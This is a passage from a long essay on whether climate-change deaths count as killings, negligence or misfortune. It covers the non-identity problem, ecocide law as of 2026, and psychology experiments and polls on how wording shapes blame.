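It also counts the same deaths several times. A barrel of Norwegian oil that a German driver burns appears in Equinor's total, Norway's, Germany's and the driver's. Each of them may bear some responsibility for the whole amount, as several people can each be guilty of the same murder. But adding up the totals of every company, country and customer gives several times the actual number of deaths.

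### From everyone to one driver

The causal link between humanity's total emissions and deaths is about as firm as such links get. The estimate of 508,000 heat deaths in 2023 could be far off, and there would still be a great many people who would have lived in a cooler world. The 2025 review *Health losses attributed to anthropogenic climate change* also describes research tracing deaths of newborns in 29 poorer countries and deaths in Hurricane Harvey to warming. The biologist Colin Carlson has calculated that warming had killed about four million people since 2000 through malnutrition, floods, diarrhoea, malaria and heart disease alone. Hardly any of their death certificates will mention climate, but that is normal for deaths of this kind. London's Great Smog of 1952 killed about 12,000 people, and establishing coal smoke as the cause did not require tracing each death to a particular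 chimney.

The evidence firmly establishes that a large emitter has warmed the planet by a measurable amount and made many heatwaves hotter. Some people have almost certainly died earlier than they would have without the company's products, but the number attributed to it depends partly on the method of counting. Suppose a producer is responsible for 0.1°C of the 1.3°C of warming and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that deaths rise with the square of the warming. The producer's share of the warming is 8%. Removing its 0.1°C from today's climate would reduce deaths by 15%, but adding 0.1°C to a climate nobody else had warmed would cause less than 1% of today's deaths. All three figures are correct answers to slightly different questions, so a prosecutor could use the 15% and a defence lawyer the figure below 1%.

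The forecast of about 100 deaths for the coal plant in the example is very low for a real plant. By Bressler's central estimate, an average American coal plant causes 904 deaths with one year's emissions, so it would cause 100 in about six weeks, or in about twelve if the world holds warming to 2.4°C. Thirty years of running would cause thousands of deaths, probably more than ten thousand.

The plant's owners also can't be quite as certain as they seemed that it will kill people. If the plant emits enough to cause 100 deaths on Bressler's central figure, his low estimate is that it saves about 76 lives, by making winters milder, and his high estimate is that it costs about 300. Owners who knew only this would be running a serious risk of killing people, but would lack the practical certainty that separates knowledge from recklessness in criminal law. Deaths from hunger, floods and disease,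 which Bressler leaves out, bring them closer to certainty. The more coal a company burns, the less likely it is that its emissions fell between thresholds and caused no extra deaths.

That hope is quite realistic for one person. A drive that emits ten kilograms of carbon dioxide has about one chance in 440,000 of adding a death, if Bressler's central figure and the staircase picture are both right. Over a lifetime, the average American's emissions come to between a seventh and a third of a death on Bressler's and Parncutt's central figures, which is serious expected harm and a reason to emit less. But no one could ever identify the person who died. If the weather is chaotic, the driver may also have saved as many people as she killed, and no one could identify them either.

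## Who the victims are and what they are owed

Suppose the old woman who died alone in her top-floor flat during a heat wave was one of the coal plant's 100 victims, though no scientist could establish this. Her claims while she was alive, and her family's claims afterwards, depend on how we describe her death.

| Her death as | What she could claim | From whom | What her family could claim |
|---|---|---|---|
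| A killing | That nobody kills her, even for other people's benefit | The plant's owners | Compensation, an admission of guilt and perhaps punishment |
| A negligent death | That people take reasonable care not to endanger her | Owners who should have asked about the risk | Compensation, and sometimes a conviction |
| A death not prevented | Aid, such as a phone call or a cool room | The city and the national government, within what they can afford | An explanation, and compensation if officials had a legal duty to help |
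| A misfortune | Nothing as of right | Nobody in particular | Sympathy, and whatever help neighbours or a welfare state offer |

The philosopher Jeff McMahan points out in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem* (2021) that a right to be saved is almost always weaker than a right not to be killed, so her claim on the city is weaker than her claim on the owners. If the city can afford only one cool room and puts it on a street with more old people, she has no complaint against it.

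The difference between a killing and a negligent death matters less to her family's finances. Damages mostly replace what the family has lost, so a court might well award similar sums for both. But if the owners took every reasonable precaution, a negligence claim fails and the family gets nothing.

Some deaths are misfortunes. Emitters owe nothing to families whose relatives would have died of heat even without climate change. But the political theorist Judith Shklar warned in *The Faces of Injustice* (1990) that people in power are quick to see misfortune where victims see injustice.

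The family of a woman killed by heat can't tell whether she would have died without climate change. California's highest court dealt with a similar problem in 1980, when it let women sue the makers of DES, a drug their mothers had taken in pregnancy, although they couldn't prove which company had made the pills. Each company paid according to its share of the market. Since climate change accounts for about 70% of heat deaths, a climate fund could likewise pay every bereaved family 70% of full compensation and charge emitters according to their share of the warming. Some families would get too much and others too little, but the emitters' total bill would be about right. The comparison is imperfect because DES had certainly harmed the women who sued, whereas the heat might have killed this woman even without climate change.

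### People who would not otherwise exist

These claims all assume that the victim would have been better off if nobody had burned the coal. That may be false for people born long after the burning.

Suppose the world keeps burning coal, and in 2126 a flood made worse by warming kills a woman called Amina at the age of 50. If governments had cut emissions sharply a century earlier, they would have changed where people worked, how they travelled and whom they met. Amina's great-grandparents might never have met, and even if they had, couples would have conceived at different times, from different eggs and sperm, and had different children. In that cleaner world, Amina would not have existed, and somebody else would have lived to 80. If her life was worth living, it is hard to say that the coal made her worse off.

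This is the non-identity problem, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in the 1980s. McMahan stresses that the problem would remain even if we knew who will be alive in 2126, because those people would still owe their existence to the policies that endanger them.

One response is that Amina has rights however she came to exist, perhaps including a right to some minimum quality of life. But if the minimum is the same in every age, most parents before modern times wronged their children by having them, since nearly everyone's life was short and poor. If the minimum depends on what is possible, Amina can't claim more than a hot world allows, because she could not have lived in any other.

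A right not to be killed looks more promising, and McMahan tests it with two cases. In the first, a couple can have a child only if the woman takes a fertility drug that will slowly poison the child, who will die at 60. He thinks she may take it. In the second, a couple take a pill that makes sex more enjoyable but poisons any child they conceive in the same way. They wait a few hours for it to work, so they conceive a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. McMahan thinks they act wrongly.

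Both children die at 60 because of a pill a parent took, and neither could have existed without it. If the second couple violated their child's right not to be killed, so did the first. McMahan concludes that this right doesn't apply when the act that kills someone was also necessary for them to have a worthwhile life. The second couple act wrongly because they could easily have had a different child who would have lived longer. Similarly, he thinks causing catastrophic warming a century from now is wrong because it brings worse-off people into existence instead of better-off ones.

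McMahan doesn't deny that the pills kill, so Amina's death may still be a killing. But she would have no complaint against the people who burned the coal, and people call a death a killing in large part to say that the victim has such a complaint.

Parfit thought that the objection to harming future people is equally strong whether or not the same people would have existed otherwise. McMahan disagrees. He imagines that every state except one has agreed to stop climate change, and that the last is large enough to ruin the effort. The others could force it to comply by fighting a war that would kill many innocent civilians. If the war would be barely justified when it saved particular people from death, he doubts that it would still be justified when it only ensured that different, luckier people were born.

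McMahan sharpens this doubt with two smaller cases. In the first, a murderer is about to kill 20 people aged 50 who would otherwise live to 80, and the only way to stop him will also kill an innocent bystander. In the second, a wrongdoer is about to do something that will prevent the births of 20 people who would live to 80, and will instead cause 20 different people to exist and then kill them at 50. Stopping him will also kill a bystander. McMahan thinks the bystander's death is justifiable in the first case and doubtful in the second. He therefore concludes that the objection to causing climate change in the distant future is weaker than most of us assume. He finds this distressing and says he would be happy to be proved wrong.

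The verdict on the two groups of 20 is hard to reject, but people can sometimes have a legitimate complaint about an arrangement without which they would not exist. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery. The child would not otherwise have existed and may have a life worth living, yet most people feel that the couple wrong the child. McMahan could reply that enslaving the child is a separate act, which the buyer could still decide against.

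That reply is fair, but it also supports Amina's claim. Once she is born, a government that doesn't warn her about the flood makes her worse off. So does a company that could remove its carbon dioxide from the air during her lifetime but doesn't. The non-identity problem applies only to decisions that helped determine who was born. The mother who took the fertility drug would surely have to buy an antidote if somebody invented one. Similarly, a state or company that lasts for a century can wrong Amina by failing to prevent the harm its emissions cause, even if it did not wrong her by emitting.

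### People already alive

The non-identity problem doesn't arise for people already alive when the emissions occur, and it hardly arises for those born soon afterwards. McMahan sets them aside because they don't raise the puzzle that interests him, not because they matter less.

More of the victims are already alive than the phrase "over the next century" suggests. Heat mostly kills old people, and someone who dies at 85 in 2110 was born in 2025. If a coal plant opens in 2026, most of the old people its emissions kill over the following 80 years are already alive, but a small child who dies of malaria in 2090 has not been born yet. Juliana Leon was already an adult when Exxon's researchers wrote down their warnings, so she did not owe her existence to the oil sold since then.

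The philosopher Michael Otsuka argues that the non-identity problem also doesn't apply to most victims of any one person's emissions. In his view, only large policies change who is born all over the world. A single driver affects very few conceptions, so most of the driver's victims would have existed anyway and have an ordinary complaint. This argument fits badly with Broome's view of the weather. If a Sunday drive changes the weather everywhere within a few decades, it also changes which evenings people stay at home, and so which children they have.

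### Victims nobody can name

Even victims who are already alive are usually anonymous. Nobody at the coal company can say which 100 people will die. Economists and philosophers call such people statistical victims, as opposed to identified victims, whom we can pick out in advance. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1968 that the public will send money to save one sick girl whose story is in the newspaper, but will hardly notice if a lack of tax revenue makes a hospital worse and a few more patients die.

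Some philosophers think this preference is partly justified. Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless doctors vaccinate them. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. Another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in each child, so about 1,000 will die, but it protects the rest completely. A third also protects the rest completely but is certain to fail in 1,000 children whom doctors can already name. Frick thinks it is permissible to choose the second vaccine over the first, because the gamble is in every child's interest, but not the third, because doctors could not justify that choice to the 1,000.

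Opponents reply that about 1,000 children die either way, and that each is a particular child whether or not anyone knows beforehand who they are. On the view they reject, if a genetic test identified the children whom the second vaccine would fail, a permissible choice would become forbidden, although the same children would die.

The coal plant's owners can't use Frick's argument even if it is correct. The gamble he defends is acceptable because each child gains from it, but a farmer in Bangladesh gains nothing from a plant that lights somebody else's home. The argument would help the owners only if the people at risk were also the customers and the electricity was worth the danger to each of them. Anonymity doesn't normally excuse a killer either. A man who leaves a bomb in a railway station is a murderer even if he has no idea who will be standing there.

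The distinction between known and unknown victims matters more when a government is choosing whom to help. Many people would spend more to rescue ten villagers from a rooftop than to prevent ten unknown deaths in later floods. A minister who always follows that instinct will pay for helicopters and neglect sea walls, and more people will drown.

### Harm spread thinly

The philosopher Augustin Fragnière has argued that causing the same total harm is less wrong when it is spread thinly over many people than when it all falls on one. This is plausible for many harms. Stealing £10,000 from one pensioner seems worse than stealing £1 from each of 10,000. If this holds for climate change, a driver whose emissions harm everybody slightly does less wrong than if the same total harm fell on one person.

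McMahan uses similar reasoning against Otsuka. He accepts Broome's estimate that the lifetime emissions of someone in a rich country shorten other people's lives by about four months in total. Spread over ten billion people, that is about a thousandth of a second each. He thinks we might be justified in killing someone to stop him from taking four months from one person, but not to stop him from taking a thousandth of a second from each of ten billion. He adds that many of those people emit too, which weakens their complaints. This is a fair reply to people who emit about as much, but not to those who emit very little, such as a farmer who has never owned a car.

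There is serious doubt about whether people who contribute to climate change are excused because the harm each does is spread thinly. Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. The victims end up in agony, and it would be odd to tell them that each torturer had done almost nothing wrong. Spreading harm thinly excuses much less when many people do it at once and know that others are doing the same.

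The other doubt follows from Garrett Cullity's argument that deaths come one at a time, and it seems decisive when the harm is death. Emissions spread risk thinly across many people, but each person who dies bears the whole harm. If a typical victim loses ten years of life, an expected loss of four months equals about a one in 30 chance of killing someone. McMahan calls the chance that one person's emissions tip a storm over a threshold "less than negligible", which is hard to reconcile with the estimate he accepts. Fragnière's principle fits some other harms better, such as slightly more expensive bread or a few more uncomfortable nights. It doesn't fit the coal plant, whose 100 victims each lose years of life.

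### Animals and ecosystems

Charges of murder, manslaughter and failure to rescue normally concern human victims. But the biologist Christopher Harley estimates that the 2021 heat dome also killed more than a billion mussels, barnacles and other seashore animals. McMahan says the effects of climate change on animals matter a great deal morally, but leaves them for another occasion.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem arises much sooner for wild animals than for people. Most mice die within a couple of years, so nearly every mouse that warming harms in 2040 will be one that might not have existed if people had emitted less. This makes it difficult to say what emitters owe to individual wild animals. A coral reef or a forest is different because it lasts for centuries and exists whether or not we burn coal. Emissions can therefore make a particular reef worse off than it would have been. Accordingly,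 campaigners have put most of their effort into making ecocide, the destruction of ecosystems, a crime.

In 2021 a panel of lawyers that the Stop Ecocide Foundation had convened, with Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow as its chairs, proposed a definition for the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. According to Stop Ecocide International's *Legal definition of ecocide drafted by Independent Expert Panel* (2021), a person commits ecocide if three conditions hold:

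1. The person does something unlawful or "wanton", which means recklessly disregarding damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits.
2. The person knows that the act is substantially likely to cause serious damage to the environment.
3. The likely damage is severe, and also either widespread or long-term.

Severe damage includes "grave impacts on human life". Damage is widespread if, for example, it crosses a border or affects an entire species, and long-term if nature can't repair it within a reasonable time. Under this definition, deaths would help to show how serious the damage was, but the crime would require neither deaths nor actual damage, because the person only has to know that serious damage is likely.

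### Between intent and negligence

The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and judges at the International Criminal Court have generally taken this to mean that the defendant was virtually certain of the result. Hardly any polluter would meet that standard. Someone who clears a forest wants the timber or the land, and may think the damage is likely but not certain. Some earlier proposals would have allowed convictions regardless of what the defendant knew.

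The panel chose a standard between these. In *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*, a 2026 collection of expert comments, the law lecturer Rachel Killean says that "wanton" is close to recklessness. She points out that prosecutors would have to prove that the defendant knew damage was likely and decided to go ahead although it was clearly excessive. The word "knowledge" is therefore misleading for anyone used to the *Model Penal Code*, where it requires practical certainty rather than likelihood.

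The coal plant's owners who accept a one-in-five chance of 500 deaths could perhaps be guilty, if that chance counts as a "substantial likelihood", but owners who never asked about the risk could not be guilty.

### Ecocide law in 2026

Vanuatu formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute in September 2024, and member states were still considering it in May 2026. In December 2025, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor adopted a policy on using the crimes already in the statute to address environmental damage.

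National parliaments have moved faster. Mauritius made ecocide a crime in April 2026, with up to ten years in prison, and Belgium's law came into force on 1 September, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. Croatia's government sent a bill to parliament two weeks later, and two Argentine Senate committees had approved another in June. The group's tracker, *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening*, also lists a Mexican bill in September and Iran's call in October for ecocide to become an international crime. Stop Ecocide International campaigns for these laws, and most of the entries on its lists are proposals.

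*Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) describes a rival proposal to add "environmental destruction" to the list of crimes against humanity in a new UN treaty, which would oblige states to prosecute such crimes themselves. But a crime against humanity has to be part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Selling coal endangers civilians, but it would be a stretch to call it an attack on them.

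Ukraine has charged two Russian generals with ecocide over a 2022 attack on the Oskil dam, which drained a reservoir and flooded land downstream. Kazak, Kopytsia and Puhach (2026) report in *Beyond Defining Ecocide* that even in this case, investigators and courts face a difficult question about what counts as harm. In a climate case, they would also have to connect the harm to a defendant.

### Can emitting be ecocide?

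Rosemary Mwanza, a Kenyan law lecturer writing in the same collection as Killean, thinks some conduct that drives climate change could be ecocide in principle, although most emissions would not qualify. She relies on the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion, which said that states have a duty to prevent harm to the climate even when many of them contribute to it. She argues that if a duty applies despite so many contributors, a criminal law could target people who knowingly make substantial contributions.

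Her argument is a good answer to the objection that no one is criminally responsible for climate change because everyone contributes to it. Prosecutors would still need to prove what a particular defendant did and knew before that person could be sent to prison.

The test that weighs damage against social and economic benefits is another obstacle, since a coal company can always point to the homes and hospitals it powers. Killean would drop the word "clearly" from "clearly excessive" and perhaps ban some destruction, such as wiping out a species, whatever the benefits. Defenders of the test reply that without it the law would criminalise far too much ordinary activity. They have a point, since a judge who ignored the benefits of electricity would have to condemn nearly every government.

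The court may be the biggest problem. It can try only individuals, so a company could let an executive take the blame and keep operating. The United States, China and India, three of the largest emitters, aren't members. Christopher Lentz, another contributor to the 2026 collection, reports that 33 people wanted by the court were still at large at the end of 2025 and that the United States had sanctioned eight of its 18 judges. He thinks states should add a crime only if they will also give the court enough support to prosecute it.

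Ecosystems would gain little directly from a conviction. The court can award reparations to people and organisations, but not to a species or a river. Judges could order a company director to pay for replanting a forest, but only to satisfy a human victim's claim.

### Endangering humanity

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes a different international crime, postericide, which she defines as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Near extinction means that some process is under way which would kill everyone, or nearly everyone, if it continued, not simply that few people are left.

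Catriona McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving. A prosecutor doesn't have to show that a particular driver would have hit anyone, only that driving with that much alcohol in the blood is a dangerous type of act. In the same way, a court could convict someone of postericide even if nobody had died, and without tracing any death to particular emissions.

Ordinary people who drive and heat their homes would not be guilty, because McKinnon doesn't think their conduct is wrongful. She has more powerful people in mind. In one of her examples, a US president who calls climate change a hoax leaves the Paris Agreement, China follows, and the world eventually warms by 7°C. In another, a fossil fuel company cools the planet with reflective particles while emissions continue. The company then collapses, the cooling stops, and temperatures rise quickly.

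McKinnon's proposal avoids much of the non-identity problem. On one reading, the guilty answer to future people, who might owe their existence to the crime. On another, they answer to those alive now, because people who share a political world owe it to one another to preserve decent institutions for whoever comes next. So a citizen today could complain about a reckless president without claiming to speak for Amina. Such a president damages security, which McKinnon thinks everyone needs in order to enjoy any other right.

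Nearly everything then depends on whether the danger is real. Her climate examples involve about 7°C of warming, far more than the 4.1°C by 2100 in Bressler's hot scenario, and she doesn't argue that any actual person has committed the crime. She also worries that adding the crime to international law could weaken an already fragile system, or lead powerful people to hide what they are doing and so make the danger worse. The crime wouldn't apply to the plant's owners, because their emissions may kill 100 people but don't bring humanity close to extinction.

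## Whether wording changes how people assign blame

Rebecca Solnit wanted people to call climate change violence because she thought the name would change the debate. Psychologists can test predictions like this. Telling people that a company killed someone might make them blame the company more, feel more sympathy for the victim, or support different climate policies. It could have one of these effects without the others, so someone might blame an oil company more and still oppose a carbon tax.

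Most of the evidence concerns blame, and most of that comes from stories about trains, salad dressing and company chairmen, not climate deaths.

### Salad dressing

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania to judge John, a club tennis player who is about to face a far better player, Ivan, in a final. Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper, and the club's house dressing contains it. John hopes Ivan will eat it and sleep badly. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another Ivan orders it himself while John keeps quiet. Either way, Ivan gets a stomach ache and John wins.

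The students rated John's morality from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100. Of the students, 37 of the 57 (65%) rated his silence less bad than his recommendation, and only one rated it worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident protects an acquaintance either by lying to the police or by saying nothing, and 68% thought her silence less bad than the lie. Psychologists call this pattern omission bias. The word "bias" implies that the distinction is a mistake, which many philosophers deny.

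The students mostly explained their judgments in terms of causation. Of the 26 who judged John's silence more leniently and answered the questions about causation clearly, 22 said that he did more to cause the stomach ache when he recommended the dressing. Intention mattered less. In a follow-up with 36 people, John is about to recommend the dressing, and either he does so or Ivan orders it before he speaks. Of the 33 who agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings, ten still thought the recommendation worse. One participant who didn't distinguish between the endings wrote that the silent John had "less blood on his hands" but was just as immoral.

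The students in these small groups saw the endings side by side, which could have prompted them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one ending to each story. People who read about an action still judged it more harshly than others judged inaction. The gap was a little under half a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the action would give the harsher rating about 63% of the time. Participants also rated actions as more intentional than inaction, and as more of a cause of the outcome.

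*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average gap of about the same size. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.77 standard deviations, and there were some signs that journals had favored striking results. The gap was larger when people judged morality and blame than when they chose what to do.

### Levers and footbridges

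Calling a death a killing usually implies that someone caused it by acting. It also suggests that they meant to, and perhaps that they touched the victim. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) separated these features. On a Harvard website, 332 people read 32 short scenarios and rated what the main character did from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The scenarios formed 18 pairs, and the two in each pair differed in only one respect. The researchers then asked people to explain some of the differences in their ratings.

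| What differed | The worse-rated case in one pair | The other case | Average gap over six pairs | Explanations that accounted for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action or omission | Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people | Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, and doesn't | 0.9 points | 81% |
| Means or side effect | Evan, as above | Dennis diverts the boxcar to save the five, and his lever also drops a man in front of it | 0.5 points | 32% |
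| Physical contact or none | Frank pushes the man off the footbridge | Evan, as above | 0.5 points | 60% |

In 17 of the 18 pairs, the difference was too large to attribute to chance. So people distinguish between the terror bomber and the tactical bomber, even if they have never heard of the doctrine of double effect. But fewer than a third of their explanations could account for the distinction. Some people said they didn't know why they had answered that way, and others denied that there was any difference or claimed to have pressed the wrong button. Someone who calls an oil executive a murderer should therefore expect many listeners to object without being able to say why, though their objection may still be sound.

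People could usually tell that physical contact had affected their answers, but they were reluctant to defend it as a moral reason. That partly supports Solnit's complaint that we notice the poor man's knife more readily than the rich man's factory. The coal plant's owners never touch anyone, and they foresee the deaths but don't intend them, so two of the three features would make people more lenient towards them. All three would make people more lenient towards a minister who fails to stop the plant.

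Cushman and Young (2011) found that the first two distinctions work largely through nonmoral judgments. This fits the students' answers about John, whom they blamed less when they thought he had caused less. If so, the easiest way to change how much people blame an emitter may be to change who they think caused the death. "The company killed her" names the company as the cause, while "she died in a heat wave" leaves the company out.

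All these experiments changed what somebody did, but people who argue about climate deaths often agree on what the company did and disagree about what to call it. The closest evidence comes from research on valence framing, in which people read the same facts in positive or negative terms, such as how many patients a treatment saves or how many die. McDonald et al. (2021) combined 146 such experiments on moral judgment, with 49,564 participants. When different people read the two versions, their judgments differed by half a standard deviation on average, but by only 0.22 after a correction for unpublished results. At that size, someone who read the harsher wording would judge more harshly than someone who read the milder wording about 56% of the time, against 50% if the wording made no difference. So wording alone probably has a small effect.

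### The chairman who doesn't care

The philosopher Joshua Knobe ran an experiment using a story close to the climate debate. For *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), he approached 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version of the story, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make money. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Of the people who read this version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally.

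The other version replaced "harm" with "help". The chairman cares just as little about the environment and wants the money just as much, but only 23% said he helped the environment intentionally.

Knobe then tried a military story on 42 people. A lieutenant sends a squad up a hill, knowing that the enemy will kill some of them, and says he doesn't care what happens to them. In this version, 77% said he acted intentionally, compared with 30% when the same order happened to move the men out of danger. Across both experiments, on a scale that went up to 6, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. The more praise or blame people gave, the more likely they were to call the side effect intentional.

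The result has held up well. The entry *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* in FORRT's replication database lists two successful replications, one of which found a larger effect than Knobe did. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, June 2026) reports results from a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. Of those who read about a harmful side effect, 90.5% called it intentional, compared with 7.5% of those who read about a helpful one. The size of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether the respondent was a manager, but not with personality.

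There is at least one exception. An Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), tested 16 scenarios on 416 students, 26 per scenario, and didn't find the pattern in any of them. Because the groups were so small and the stories were different, it is hard to tell whether the students, the scenarios or chance explains the result.

### What "intentionally" means here

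Knobe's results may support Andreas Malm's argument that an oil company's lack of intention "begins to fill up" once it knows that its business kills people. Most people seem to agree that a businessman can intentionally do a harm he wasn't aiming at, but how much this helps Malm's argument depends on why they say so.

Knobe thought that people first judge a harm to be bad, and that this judgment influences whether they call it intentional. If he is right, the public's agreement that an oil company intentionally kills is weak support for calling it a murderer, because that agreement may only reflect the blame people already felt.

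A rival explanation is that people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, without really believing it, because denying it sounds like letting him off. In 2021 Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood seemed to confirm this. When people were asked to rate a statement that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally but did so knowingly and deserved blame, they no longer said he had acted intentionally.

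In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler suspected that people had accepted the whole statement only because they agreed with the part about blame. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, covering every combination of intentional or not and blameworthy or not. This let people blame the chairman without calling the harm intentional, but 52% ranked "intentionally, and he should be blamed" first, and only 21% chose "not intentionally, but he should be blamed". In a second study of 250 people, ratings hardly changed when people could see all four statements instead of one. Most people who call the harm intentional therefore seem to believe that it was.

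Other researchers think that blame distorts people's judgment, or that people assume things about the chairman's attitude that the story leaves out. Schmidt-Petri and his colleagues doubt that a single explanation fits everyone, because some people don't show the effect.

Knobe's experiments also differ from the case of climate deaths. The chairman says he doesn't care about the harm, whereas the coal plant's owners would be glad if nobody died. Knobe also asked about harm to the environment, and in the military story he asked whether the lieutenant had intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire. Someone could easily say yes to that and still deny that the lieutenant had intentionally killed them. The results therefore suggest that most people would say an indifferent oil executive intentionally harms the climate, but they don't show that people would say he intentionally kills.

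### War, race and moral violation

Experiments on climate wording have mostly measured urgency and support for action. In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) gave people a short article about American efforts to cut emissions. It described a "war" against climate change, a "race" against it, or the "issue" of climate change. According to The Conversation, 3,000 Americans took part and the articles were otherwise identical. People who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and were more willing to save energy and other resources. Responses to the "issue" version usually fell in between.

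In this article, the enemy in the war is climate change itself, and everybody is on the same side. Calling climate deaths "mass killing" makes some of the readers' own companies and governments the enemy, which might have quite different effects. A year later, the same researchers warned in *War metaphors in public discourse* (2018) that the effect of war metaphors depends heavily on context and can be harmful.

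Huang, Yang and Chu (2022), in *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations*, came closer to an accusation of wrongdoing. They wrote seven short messages about the effects of climate change, each appealing to a moral concern. Some appealed to care or fairness through topics such as human health and global inequality. Others appealed to loyalty, authority or purity through national security, God's creation or clean water. Messages that people found more credible drew more support for climate policy and more willingness to act. The more liberal readers were, the more credible they tended to find the care and fairness appeals relative to the others.

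If "mass killing" appeals to any of these, it appeals to care. Huang and colleagues' result suggests that the phrase would persuade people only if they found it believable, and many would take it for an exaggeration. An activist who talks about murder and a billion deaths may lose credibility and persuade fewer people than one who uses milder words. This is only an inference, because the messages in the study all described harm and none accused a company of causing it.

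Other tests of moral wording have shown little effect. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested five moral frames on 715 American adults in a preregistered experiment. Messages that matched a reader's own moral concerns didn't increase support for climate policy, but people thought mismatched messages were less effective. In *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, Singh and Swanson described the consequences of climate change in terms of national security, human rights or the environment, and found no overall effect on opinion. The human rights frame is the closest of these to a claim that the victims have been wronged.

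Strong language can also make people angry at others who have no particular connection to emissions. In a 2024 experiment summarised by The Society Pages, Viktoria Spaiser and her colleagues at the University of Leeds told people about the threat from climate change. Respondents with authoritarian views were more likely to support harsher penalties for criminals. The experiment didn't test accusations of mass murder, but those seem at least as likely to make people angry. They could also put off readers who drive and fly, if those readers think they are being accused.

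### Sympathy for the victims

Sympathy is the least tested of the three effects. The climate experiments above mainly measured urgency, credibility and support for action, not how sorry people felt for those who die.

The best evidence is indirect and comes from the salad dressing case. Spranca and colleagues asked students to imagine themselves on a jury after Ivan sued John for the $10,000 he had lost and another $10,000 for pain and suffering. Ivan had the same stomach ache and lost the same prize in every ending, but 34 students wanted John to pay more if he had recommended the dressing than if he had kept quiet. Fourteen would have made him pay the same, and seven would have given Ivan nothing.

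So the victim's compensation depended on what somebody else had done. If jurors think this way about climate deaths, the family of a woman killed by a company's emissions will receive more than the family of a woman who died because a city opened no cool room, although both women lost the same thing. But a larger award may reflect a wish to punish John rather than greater concern for Ivan. An experiment on sympathy would have to measure concern for victims separately, for instance by inviting people to donate to a family after reading about the death. It should also vary whether the victim has a name, since the preference for identified victims could easily be larger than any effect of the word "killed".

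### Polls on prosecution

People sometimes cite polls as evidence that the public already considers climate deaths a crime. The most relevant poll comes from Data for Progress, which The Hill's *Majority of US voters support holding fossil fuel companies liable* calls a left-leaning polling firm. The New Republic's *Life in a Warming World* says the firm ran the poll with Public Citizen, where David Arkush works, so the sponsors had an interest in the result.

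Kenyon's *Prosecuting Climate Homicide* reports results from a survey of 1,206 likely voters on 3 and 4 May 2024, with a margin of error of three points. The first question was whether oil and gas firms should be "held legally accountable for their contributions to climate change", and it mentioned extreme weather and public health as examples. Overall, 62% said yes, as did 84% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 40% of Republicans.

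Another question, as quoted by EcoWatch, began "Knowing what you do now" and asked whether people supported or opposed criminal charges to hold the companies accountable for "deaths caused by their contributions to climate change". Overall, 49% supported charges, including 68% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans. The wording presupposes that the companies caused deaths, which a jury would have to decide. Respondents who doubted this could only show it by opposing the charges.

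Another result in the same poll hints that the question affected the answer. The pollsters asked people who favoured legal accountability what the companies should answer for, and let them pick several items from a list. Of these people, 43% picked "human deaths", the same share as picked the loss of plants and wildlife, and fewer than the 54% who picked endangering the public. Since 62% of voters favoured legal accountability, only about 27% of all voters picked deaths, but 49% supported criminal charges when the question mentioned deaths directly. The two questions differ in other ways, so this isn't a proper experiment, but it is a reason for caution about quoting the 49% alone.

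Asking voters whether the companies had deceived the public made surprisingly little difference to support for criminal charges. In the poll, 60% agreed that oil and gas companies had known about climate change for more than 70 years and then run a disinformation campaign. When the pollsters asked about criminal charges again, support went from 68% to 69% among Democrats, from 56% to 55% among Black voters, and from 54% to 55% among voters under 45. Perhaps most people had already heard the accusation or had made up their minds. The poll offers no evidence that telling voters about the deception will win them over to prosecution.

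The poll measures opinion about one proposal. It can't show how labels such as "murder", "manslaughter" and "failure to prevent" would change that opinion, because the pollsters didn't randomly assign different labels to different respondents.

### The coal plant

The invented coal plant would make a good experiment. Everyone would read the same account of the plant, the forecast and the owners' hopes. One group would also read that the owners are "committing mass killing", another that they are "guilty of negligence", and a third that they are "failing to prevent 100 deaths", while a fourth would read no label. All four groups would then say how much they blame the owners, how sorry they feel for the victims, and whether the government should close the plant.

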